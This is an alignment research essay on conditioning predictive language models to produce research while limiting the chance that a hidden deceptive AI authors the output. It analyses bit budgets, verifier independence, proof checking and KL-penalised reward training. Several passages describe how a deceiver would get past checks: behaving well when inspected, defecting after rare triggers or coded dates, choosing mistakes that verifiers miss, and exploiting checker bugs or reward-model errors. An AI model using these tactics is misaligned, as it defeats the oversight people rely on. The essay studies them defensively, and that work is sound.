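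Stating openly how each result came about would therefore help, but the record would then contain more research written by AI, which makes the model more likely to predict an AI as the next author. Hubinger and colleagues also advise people who act on a model's predictions to choose actions partly for how reasonable they look, and to prefer a few actions with broad effects to many with narrow ones. On that advice, the group should publish two or three substantial results rather than many small, surprising ones.

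Publishing also means that the serial work has to happen in real time. Each round includes checking a paper, letting other people react to it and training a new model, so a group that wants its paper within twelve months could manage very few rounds. The checking may catch a bad step before the next one depends on it, if we drop the assumption that merely reading a manipulated output is fatal.

### A month at a time

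Jermyn also suggested moving the predicted world in small steps toward a future in which people have turned away from building AI, for instance because a widespread religion values only the products of human work. Conditioning on such a future directly would be dangerous, because many large changes in human values at once look like the work of a hidden AI. The user would instead begin with a mild condition that delays AI by a few years, such as a US ban on exporting chip designs. They would then explore slightly different futures, perhaps a month at a time, and look for a likely and entirely human path.

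The delay has to be the first step, so that nobody builds a dangerous AI while the slower changes are under way.

However, small steps do not reduce the total. Suppose the group draws two continuations for each month and keeps the better one, so that each choice uses at most 1 bit. If a deceptive AI can always produce the better continuation, its odds double every month. After a year the group has used 12 bits and the risk is 0.4%. After two years it has used 24 bits and the risk is 94%.

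Gradual exploration is still useful for finding a less improbable route. A user who goes month by month can see which turn of events the model gives a low probability and try another, which isn't possible when the whole future is specified in advance. Discarded branches also count towards the limit for the series if somebody reads them.

### Retraining on gradually better outputs

Another way to take small steps is to retrain the model between requests. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* discusses systems that first learn to imitate people's attempts at a task, each labelled with its score. In its preferred version, the developer asks for an attempt at, say, the 95th percentile of the scores seen so far, then adds the new attempts to the training data. This raises the 95th percentile, so the next request is slightly more ambitious. In a comment on Jermyn's post about quantilizers,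 a reader applied the idea to research. The user would only ever ask for the work of a pretty good biologist, while retraining slowly raised the quality of the work the model produced for that request.

The hope is that bad behaviour would spread slowly. If the system discovers a deceptive strategy that scores very highly, it will at first look unlike anything in the training data, so it may take many rounds to become common. In the meantime, people could notice the first attempts and mark them down. The post suggests keeping a fixed share of the data human-generated, perhaps half, to slow the drift further.

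It also lists reasons for doubt. Desirable and undesirable behaviour may not be very different, in which case undesirable behaviour could appear suddenly. A model might also be doing something alien inside, such as planning three moves ahead in a human-like picture of the world. Planning four moves ahead would then be a small internal change, but people might not anticipate the results. The post proposes experiments on how abruptly such behaviour appears but reports no results.

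Jermyn was not convinced either. A continuous path from ordinary human to superhuman performance might avoid a sudden jump from human-like authors to AI-like ones, and it seemed better than asking for a superhuman model directly. But a continuous path could just as well lead from an average human to a very dangerous misaligned model.

The arithmetic of selection supports the doubt. Keeping the top 5% can make a bad source 20 times as common, which is 4.3 bits per round. If 1 in a million outputs is manipulated at the start, the share could reach 0.8% after three rounds and 16% after four. If half of each round's data comes from the original human set, the share grows about tenfold per round and reaches 1% in the fourth, roughly one round later than without the human data. These figures assume that manipulated outputs always score in the top 5% and that nobody recognises and removes any of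 them.

Retraining has another drawback that selection from a fixed model doesn't have, because the model now learns from text that an AI wrote. Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem with imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can ask that model sub-questions, then repeats the process with the improved model. They are pessimistic about it but don't rule it out. If an early version correctly predicts what the finished training process will produce, training only reaches the same result sooner. But if any version predicts a malign superintelligence, later versions predicting the outcome will predict that superintelligence too.

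### Sampling in stages

Some statistical methods for reaching rare events resemble splitting a request. In multilevel splitting, the user starts many runs, keeps those that pass a first threshold, copies them to restore the original number and repeats this at the next threshold. Sequential Monte Carlo does much the same with partial samples: it weights each one, then copies the promising ones and drops the rest. Eshra and colleagues' rare-event method for chatbot answers works on a similar principle.

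These methods save a lot of computation. With 1,000 drafts at each of the ten steps, the group would need 10,000 partial drafts for its 20-bit paper, instead of about a million complete ones. But they aim to sample from the same distribution as plain conditioning, where 51% of the papers come from the deceptive AI. Drafts staged by that AI never fail a threshold, so their share grows by a factor of up to 4 at each one.

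A small population helps avoid this only if honest and staged drafts differ visibly early on. If each of the 1,000 drafts belonged to a definite world from the start, the chance that any of them began in a manipulated one would be 0.1%. But a language model doesn't fix the author of a draft in advance. At every token, it predicts from all the authors who could have written the text so far, weighted by their probability. If honest and staged drafts look alike, every draft that has passed all ten thresholds has the same 51% chance of continuing as the deceptive AI would.

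An appendix to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* considers a related case, a system that picks whole sequences of actions with probability proportional to their original probability times $e^{\text{reward}}$. To get the same results one action at a time, the system would have to weight each action by the average of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over everything that might follow. The post leaves open whether a model could estimate that average. If it could, choosing action by action would produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, including any bad ones.

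### Experiments with divided work

In recent experiments, whether dividing a task made language models more accurate depended heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations, holding the tools, prompts and computing budget constant. On financial analysis that divided easily, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step constrained the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams in which a coordinator checked the work before combining it.

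These losses resemble the group's problem with dependent steps but have a different cause. The teams had to compress what they knew into messages and divide a fixed budget between them. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model this as a trade-off between keeping a long context, which makes each step less reliable, and passing a summary to a fresh agent, which loses information. They tested the model on ledgers in which some transactions refer to earlier ones only by number. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000.

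Handing over to a fresh agent after every five transactions therefore improved accuracy. The divided system got the final balance right on 64% of ledgers with 20 transactions, compared with 49% for the single agent. With 50 transactions the figures were 18% and 4%, and with 100 they were 10% and zero. Anchan and Sen predicted from separate measurements of the two drawbacks that dividing the work would start to help at about ten transactions, but they didn't test ledgers that short.

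The division has to suit the task, and in at least one comparison experts designed it much better than automated systems did. Anchan and Sen discuss an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which an expert-designed division raised GPT-5's score on a task with long financial tables from 57.0 to 96.5. Systems that automatically divided the same task gained at most 6.6 points.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most extreme example of dividing a task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini, made a single move. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, discarding answers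 that were too long or badly formatted, and it finished the puzzle without a mistake.

If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the chance that the vote picks the right one with a lead of $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is 0.1%. This calculation holds only if errors are independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times, but some moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted answers helped mainly because it removed errors shared by several calls.

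Voting also works only when $p$ is above one half. If a model solved a research step correctly only 1 time in 4 and its wrong answers agreed, the same vote would choose the right answer less than 4% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the winning strategy into every prompt, so no call had to discover it.

Their system feeds each result into the next prompt, the same procedure that is so dangerous for the group. It causes no trouble there because an arrangement of disks is unremarkable in a prompt and is no evidence about who produced it. The arrangement is also a complete record of everything the next call needs. The results of the group's first nine steps, however, would be highly surprising in a prompt, and a complete record of them has at least 18 bits of improbability before the group asks for the tenth.

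## Checking outputs with independent verifiers

The improbability limit, believable wording and splitting all take effect before the model writes anything. The remaining safeguard is a verifier, meaning a person, program or model that accepts or rejects the finished text. Under the pessimistic assumptions, reading a manipulated paper even once is fatal, so only a program that runs before anyone reads it can help. If the user can survive reading the paper, checks can help a lot, especially against honest mistakes.

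### Approval inside the condition and checks outside it

Jermyn's prompt describes Alice as the best alignment researcher in the world, who has solved 47 open problems and had every solution confirmed by three proof-checking programs and seven researchers. These programs and researchers exist only in the world the model is predicting, where a deceptive Alice could have manipulated them all. *Conditioning Generative Models* therefore suggests starting the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them in the user's own world. If the user's proof checker is correct, Alice can't affect the result by manipulating her world.

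Confirmations in the prompt add bits of improbability to the condition and raise the odds of manipulation, as other corroborating documents do. Checking the actual proofs adds nothing to the condition. It gives the user new information about the text, and the user can discard the text if the result is bad.

A spot check may not be enough, though. If five of Alice's 47 proofs were wrong, a random sample of five would miss all the wrong ones 55% of the time, so the user should check every proof that later work depends on.

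Jermyn also proposed a cross-check for long works such as an alignment textbook. The user samples several versions from scenarios with slightly different timelines, resources and restrictions, then compares them. Jermyn expected this to catch obvious failures. It should work well against a blunder that occurs in only one version. But all the versions come from the same model, so a misconception in the model could appear in every one. Each version also requires a separate query, which carries its own risk of manipulation.

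### How much a check is worth

A verifier's true-acceptance rate is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its false-acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on automatic checks for AI agents, recommends always reporting both kinds of error, rejecting good outputs and accepting bad ones. A check that rejects everything never accepts a bad output, but it is useless because it also rejects every good one.

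By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{accepted})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{bad})}.$$

A verifier's acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that the output is good by the verifier's true-acceptance rate divided by its false-acceptance rate. *Odds Law* (2026) uses this as its main lemma and points out that the ratio limits how much one check can raise those odds, however the output was produced.

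If a verifier accepts 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is good by 18. When the user requires two such verifiers to accept, and their errors are independent, the factor is $0.9^2/0.05^2=324$. Independence means that among bad outputs, one verifier is equally likely to err whether or not the other does, and likewise among good outputs.

Now suppose the verifiers share a blind spot. There is a 2% share of bad outputs that all of them always accept, and each makes independent mistakes on 5% of the rest. With $k$ verifiers the factor is

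$$\frac{0.9^k}{0.02+0.98\times0.05^k}.$$

| Verifiers that must all accept | Factor if errors are independent | Factor with a shared 2% blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 | 13 |
| 2 | 324 | 36 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 36 |
| 4 | 104,976 | 33 |

With the blind spot, two verifiers give a factor of only about 36. A third adds almost nothing, because every verifier accepts nearly all the bad outputs that passed the first two. A fourth lowers the factor slightly, since it rejects another 10% of the good outputs and hardly any bad ones.

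Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general theory. Some errors are harder to spot than others, and the ones that pass each check are disproportionately the hard ones. In Han's main example, half of the answers start out correct, and a check wrongly accepts 30% of the errors. The next check accepts 51% of errors that have already passed once and 62% of those that have passed twice. An answer that passed five checks would be right 99.8% of the time if the checks were independent, but with the correlation it is right 95.3% of the time, which makes the failure rate about 20 times higher. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, so real verifiers may follow a different curve, but the selection effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

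### Redrawing until a verifier accepts

If the group checks one draft and gives up when it fails, the check can't increase the risk of manipulation, because the group can't accept a manipulated draft more often than it draws one. If the group instead keeps drawing new drafts until one passes, acceptance becomes a further condition, and its improbability counts towards the limit.

The group's six-step query has 12 bits of improbability, which covers only researchers who really managed all six steps. Suppose mistaken researchers would publish papers with the same opening seven times as often. The opening alone then has only 9 bits, because an honest paper of either kind satisfies it, but only 1 in 8 honest papers is right. The group redraws until a verifier with rates of 90% and 5% accepts. An honest draft passes with probability

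$$\tfrac18\times0.9+\tfrac78\times0.05\approx0.156,$$

so acceptance adds 2.7 bits. If a deceptive AI's drafts always pass, the chance that the group ends up with one rises from 0.05% to 0.33%. A perfect verifier would add exactly 3 bits, which brings the total back to 12. The group therefore can't get around the limit by asking for an attempt and filtering for success.

Redrawing also can't raise accuracy above a fixed limit. The odds that an honest paper is right start at 1 to 7 and rise to 18 to 7, a 72% chance, once the verifier accepts it. That chance is the same for the first accepted draft and the hundredth, so a larger computing budget doesn't improve it. A second, independent verifier would raise it to 98%.

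Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on programming tasks. They drew at least 200 solutions per task on one benchmark and 50 on another, using the benchmarks' original tests as the verifier. They ran the accepted solutions through a much larger set of hidden tests, and weaker models' accepted solutions failed these more often. For some models the failure rate was so high that even unlimited resampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. These models are old now, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to newer models too.

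They also gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each accepted but wrong solution a cost. At a cost of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. At a high enough cost, the best number was zero. The reason is that easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so long runs of rejections occur mainly on hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be false. (For some models this effect was much weaker, and the researchers could not say why.)

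The group should treat a long run of rejections as a warning that the paper eventually accepted may be wrong. If only 1 in 100 honest papers were right, the verifier would accept one draft in 17 on average, and the accepted paper would be right only 15% of the time.

### Keeping the best of many drafts

A user can also score $N$ drafts and keep the highest-scoring one, rather than accept or reject each draft. This can make any output up to $N$ times as likely, so it uses up to $\log_2 N$ bits. In the example above, keeping the best of ten accepted papers could raise the total to 15 bits and the risk of manipulation to 3.2%, which exceeds the group's 1% tolerance.

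An imperfect score can also make larger values of $N$ harmful without any manipulation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that the expected shortfall from an ideal answer is at most roughly

$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. Here $\varepsilon$ is the typical error of the score on ordinary drafts, and $C$ measures how poorly the model's drafts cover the good answers. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain a bad answer with a mistakenly high score. They also constructed cases where the growing term really does the damage.

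If the ideal is to draw only from the model's correct answers, and a draft is correct with probability $p$, then $C=1/p$, and $\log_2 C$ is the number of bits it takes to condition on a correct answer. Huang and colleagues show that in the worst case every selection method has a shortfall of at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the typical error of the score. For the group's 20-bit paper, $C$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million, so the minimum shortfall is $256\varepsilon$. Even a typical error of 0.001, on a scale where a correct paper is worth 1, could leave a shortfall of 26 percentage points.

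Huang and colleagues tested choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers from a small model on school mathematics problems. Compared with no selection, this lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the weakest of four scoring models and raised it by 13.1% with the strongest. They also propose an alternative that favours high scores but, like a quantilizer, limits how much more likely any answer can become. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of answers, $N$, grows, and with the weakest scoring model it did about as well as no selection.

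The turning point is fairly easy to find if the user knows the true quality of some outputs. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that as $N$ grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Their algorithm estimates the turning point from a sample of outputs for which both the score and the true quality are known. In one artificial test, they drew 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more drafts, a softer random choice, tuned on the true scores, gave about 10% better true quality than always taking the top draft.

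The group could use such a method against ordinary mistakes, since experts can grade a sample of papers. It doesn't work against manipulation, because nobody can correctly label which papers a hidden AI wrote.

### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

Different language models make many of the same mistakes, so using several as verifiers doesn't make the checks independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*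 (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as capability increases, and that model judges favour models similar to themselves. We therefore can't count on better models alone to solve this problem.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard way to express the overlap is

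$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With $\bar\phi=0.39$, nine judges are worth only about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The odds behind a unanimous verdict were thus about 10 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1.

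The answer key in that experiment was the majority opinion of 100 people, and some of the questions were deliberately ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. But studies of other tasks found similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges that compared pairs of chatbot answers were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used questions with definite answers and found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but there was no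 way to tell which one from the vote.

Models are especially poor at checking their own work. Han cites a study of 14 open models in which an average of 64.5% of a model's own errors remained after it checked its work, although the models caught the same errors when they came from outside. It may therefore help to present a paper to a model judge as somebody else's work.

Han's main advice is to make the verifiers more different rather than more numerous, such as by changing the model family or the kind of evidence. For the group, this might mean using a proof checker for the mathematics, a fresh run of any experiments and a human expert for the argument. These checks are likely to fail for different reasons, though the expert could still miss a false assumption that the whole field shares, and the other two checks might never test it. The group can estimate how often the verifiers miss the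 same errors by collecting at least two verdicts on each of a set of known errors. These errors have to come from the model that writes the papers, because a judge that is good at finding other mistakes may miss that model's.

### Guarantees for a model judge

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, try to prove how reliable a judge is. They start from an existing safety model and train a very small correction to it, which in one case took only 80 bits to describe. Such a simple correction can't memorise many labelled examples, so the judge's error rate on those examples is a good guide to its error rate on new ones. The guarantee adds a penalty to the error rate on the labelled examples, which grows with the length of the correction's description and shrinks with the number of examples.

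The researchers tested five judges with up to 8 billion parameters on four collections of labelled exchanges, ranging from 792 to about 300,000 examples. On the largest, they could guarantee with 95% confidence that a judge was wrong in at most 17% to 23% of cases, depending on the model. Ordinary fine-tuning, which needs much longer descriptions, gave no useful guarantee.

A research group could use such a guarantee for a fixed, repetitive task, but it is poorly suited to conditioning. The guarantee holds only while the model that writes the outputs, its settings, its system prompt and the mix of user prompts stay the same. Each new condition would change that mix, so the group would need new labelled examples and a new calculation.

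The guarantee also covers only the average error over all outputs. In the 12-bit query, 0.4% of the papers come from a deceptive AI. A judge that accepted all of those and made no other mistakes would have an error rate of 0.4%, far lower than any rate Lamb and colleagues could certify. The group needs to know the false-acceptance rate among manipulated papers alone.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and checks that every step follows from the stated rules. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as verifiers without false positives. The false-acceptance rate in the odds formula is then zero, so one acceptance is enough to establish that a proof is correct. Unlimited redrawing still makes a deceptive author more likely, but it doesn't make an accepted proof any less certain, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who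 wrote it.

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues objected that few useful outputs can be formally verified and that a valid output might still harm its reader. The first objection has become weaker, at least for mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaProof solved three of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems with computer-checked proofs, and AI systems have become much better at mathematics since.

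But people had translated the Olympiad problems into formal language by hand before AlphaProof started on them. Nobody has an agreed formal statement of "an AI trained in this way will not deceive its users". Jermyn's imagined textbook from the future contains proofs that its methods produce aligned AI, which would require such a statement. If the textbook supplies the formal statement along with the proof, the checker can confirm that the proof establishes it, but the user still has to judge whether the statement captures what people mean by safety.

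The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, has versions that differ in an important detail: whether there is an outside force. A checker would accept a correct proof of either version, so somebody has to read the formal statement to see which one was proved. Other problems are harder to notice. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, including the desired one. A familiar word such as "safe" may also have an unusual formal definition several pages earlier.

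The group is best protected if it writes the formal statement itself before the query and lets the model supply only the proof. The group then has to understand a statement of perhaps a page instead of a proof of hundreds of pages. This works only for whichever of the ten steps the group can already state precisely. For some steps, the task may be to find the right statement.

The second part of the objection still stands. A research paper also contains explanations, recommendations and perhaps computer code, and a proof checker examines none of these. A manipulator could prove a true theorem about one training method and then recommend a different method in the discussion. It could also mislead a field using only true theorems, by solving only the problems that make a dangerous approach look promising.

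To guard against this, the group could run the checker before anyone reads the proof, and keep only the verdict and the theorem statement that the group wrote itself. A manipulator could then communicate little more than a yes or a no for each query. However, the group would learn only that the theorem is true, not why, which may be of little use for the next step. A cleverly designed output could also exploit a bug in the checker. Running the proof through a second checker, written by different people, on an isolated computer would make this harder.

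### Why deception is harder to catch than error

A false-acceptance rate measured on ordinary mistakes may be completely wrong for staged papers, because a deceptive AI, unlike an honest author, chooses its mistakes to get past the verifier. This matters a lot for the group's original 20-bit paper, which, before any check, has a 51% chance of coming from a deceptive AI.

| Check the paper has passed | Share of staged papers that pass | Chance that the accepted paper is staged |
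| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 51% |
| One verifier | 5% | 5.5% |
| Two verifiers with a shared blind spot | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Two independent verifiers | 0.25% | 0.3% |
| One verifier that the AI can always satisfy | 100% | 54% |

If the verifiers caught staged papers as often as they catch mistakes, two independent ones would bring even this paper within the 1% tolerance. But if the AI can always satisfy the verifier, a paper that passes is slightly more likely to be staged than it was before the check, because the verifier rejects 10% of honest papers and no staged ones.

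Checks can still work against a deceiver when they test something that can't be faked, such as the validity of a proof. They do much worse when they test whether a text seems right to a human or model judge, because the deceiver may be good at persuading that judge.

A deceiver can also behave well whenever somebody is likely to check. Jermyn imagines an Alice who turns against her users only after some rare news event, or on dates that a scrambling formula turns into a particular code. A test on an ordinary day would find nothing wrong. Another Alice might steer humanity towards making paperclips over a million years, so gently that every step looks like a free human choice. Jermyn suspects that stranger strategies are less likely, but admits that this is only an intuition. A commenter on the post added that inspecting a subtle manipulator's work is itself dangerous, because the manipulator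 can use that work to influence the inspector.

The group can at least measure how well its verifiers catch human deception by asking skilled researchers to write papers with deliberate, well-hidden flaws and mixing them with honest ones. If the test included 59 flawed papers and a verifier caught them all, the group could be 95% confident that the verifier's false-acceptance rate for papers of that kind was below 5%. The group would still be guessing at the rate for papers by an author much more skilled than those researchers.

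## Whether the method works on models trained beyond prediction

The group's calculations assume a pure predictor, but most of the models it could use are assistants. Developers first trained these models to predict text, then used reinforcement learning to adjust them so that their outputs earn higher scores. In theory, a common form of this training is equivalent to adding another condition. The improbability limit would then still apply, but to a condition that nobody has written down.

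### Reward training as conditioning

Reinforcement learning with no restraint destroys a predictor. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the way to maximise average reward is to produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. Developers therefore often charge the model for departing from its base distribution. If $\pi_0$ is the base distribution, $\pi$ the trained model and $r(x)$ the reward for a text $x$, training maximises

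$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right].$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how much more likely the trained model makes its own outputs than the base model did, and $\beta$ sets the price. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model is

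$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base distribution as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the evidence. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is fixed and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states, so the result also covers models that act over many steps.

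If the reward is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for all others, training multiplies the odds of an acceptable text by $e^{1/\beta}$. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, this becomes ordinary conditioning on the text being acceptable. Hubinger and colleagues note that with a larger $\beta$, the reward causes only a modest update.

The risk of manipulation also carries over to models trained beyond prediction. Suppose the group rewards a model for writing the full ten-step paper. Honest and staged papers get the same reward, so training makes both more likely by the same factor. As a result, 51% of the successful papers still come from the deceptive AI.

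The penalty can also limit how much more likely training makes any text. With rewards between 0 and 1, the increase is at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, a guarantee similar to a quantilizer's. At $\beta=0.11$ the factor is about 8,900, so a source that had a 1-in-a-million probability before training stays below 1%.

A cap on the total divergence is much weaker than the group's limit, even when it is set at 13.3 bits to match. Conditioning on an event of probability $p$ produces a divergence of exactly $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and a written condition of 13.3 bits raises the manipulator's share of outputs to only 1%. But a cap of 13.3 bits allows that share to rise to 71%, because the divergence is an average over outputs. Making every output come from the manipulator would take 19.9 bits. The share reaches 71% only if staged papers score higher than honest ones, which a skilled deceiver might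 well achieve. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% regardless of the scores, the cap would have to be about 0.12 bits.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The formula describes the optimum, but real training may stop far from it, either because the network can't represent the ideal distribution or because training never finds it. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, so it has almost nothing to learn from if only one output in a million gets a reward. Korbak and colleagues also mention that average reward has been observed to rise roughly with the square root of the divergence during training, which their account doesn't explain.

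Developers don't always rely on an explicit penalty on divergence. According to Hubinger and colleagues, adding one often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. In the experiments they discuss, models trained with the penalty got more of the measured reward at the same divergence, but no more of the true reward it stood for.

That gap between measured and true reward matters even at the exact optimum. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. A language model can also find texts that exploit the reward model's mistakes. So the condition is that the reward model gives the text a high score, which is another observation that could have several causes.

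### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Jermyn's example of such a condition is a reward for text with positive sentiment. The model could predict a world of kinder people or one in which somebody censors the records, since either would explain the cheerful texts. Kinder people would help each other more, while a censored society might have little trust, so the same reward could make descriptions of people helping each other either more or less common.

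Written and trained conditions can both be ambiguous, but the group can read a written one, show it to colleagues and remove a suspicious detail. A trained condition is spread over thousands of scores and millions of network weights. If the group rewarded papers that experts find convincing, the model could learn to predict text by a more careful author or by a more persuasive one, and the scores wouldn't show which. However, training can impose conditions that no fixed text guarantees, such as "this text never involves violence".

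Something like Jermyn's ambiguity occurs in practice. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to what the examples imply about the person writing the code, who is probably malicious if they add vulnerabilities unasked but is just following instructions if the request called for them.

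Developers can, however, sometimes discover which reading a model has adopted, but only for traits that somebody has learned to recognise in its internal activity. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models' internal activity before and after this kind of training. They found several patterns associated with misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" pattern that could predict whether a model would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

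### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

The KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model, which is reassuring if the base distribution is safe. But the base model only imitates people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitator does not keep a model close to the people being imitated.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence isn't symmetric. Suppose a person never takes some action, and an imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it hasn't seen enough data to rule the action out. This is an excellent imitation by the usual measure. A trained model that also takes the action once in 1,000 times has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

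The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that gives weight to every computable explanation of its data, and more weight to shorter ones. Any explanation of how people behave can be changed to "people behave this way until event $E$, and after that they do whatever maximises the reward". If $E$ has never happened, both versions fit the data equally well. The extra instructions make the altered version $\Delta$ bits longer, so the imitator gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. A reward-seeking model can therefore wait for $E$ and then pursue nearly the maximum reward, while diverging from the imitator by about $\Delta$ bits in total.

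More training data helps very little, because it only rules out events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event of your second month of life with the simplest one from the past month. The recent event takes longer to describe, but they prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

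They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student in a conversation, and a second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher earned a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, much as in Jermyn's example. They built the teacher so that its divergence from the original model over a 256-token conversation could not exceed either 14.4 or 28.9 bits (10 or 20 in the natural-logarithm units they used).

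With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment program scored an empty reply as a neutral 0.5. The teacher used most of the budget at the start, because once the conversation had fallen silent, the original model predicted more silence. The smaller budget produced the same behaviour less consistently. A budget of 14.4 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the trained teacher's in 85% of comparisons with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger.

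The experiment shows that a model can exploit simple behaviour that its base model fails to rule out. It does not show a model waiting for an unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to show the full failure. They acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic, but argue that because it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, its failure is a warning about real systems as they become more careful.

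How much the theorem matters depends on the size of $\Delta$. In an ordinary programming language, even a short program that searches for the best policy takes hundreds of bits, so the theorem has little bearing on a single query limited to 13 bits. It is more worrying for reward training, because the limit on divergence covers the model's whole lifetime. A penalty that permits 0.01 bits of divergence per token permits 10,000 bits over a million tokens. For the group, the theorem mainly suggests that the prior probability of a hidden manipulator won't fall to zero no matter how much honest text the model has seen.

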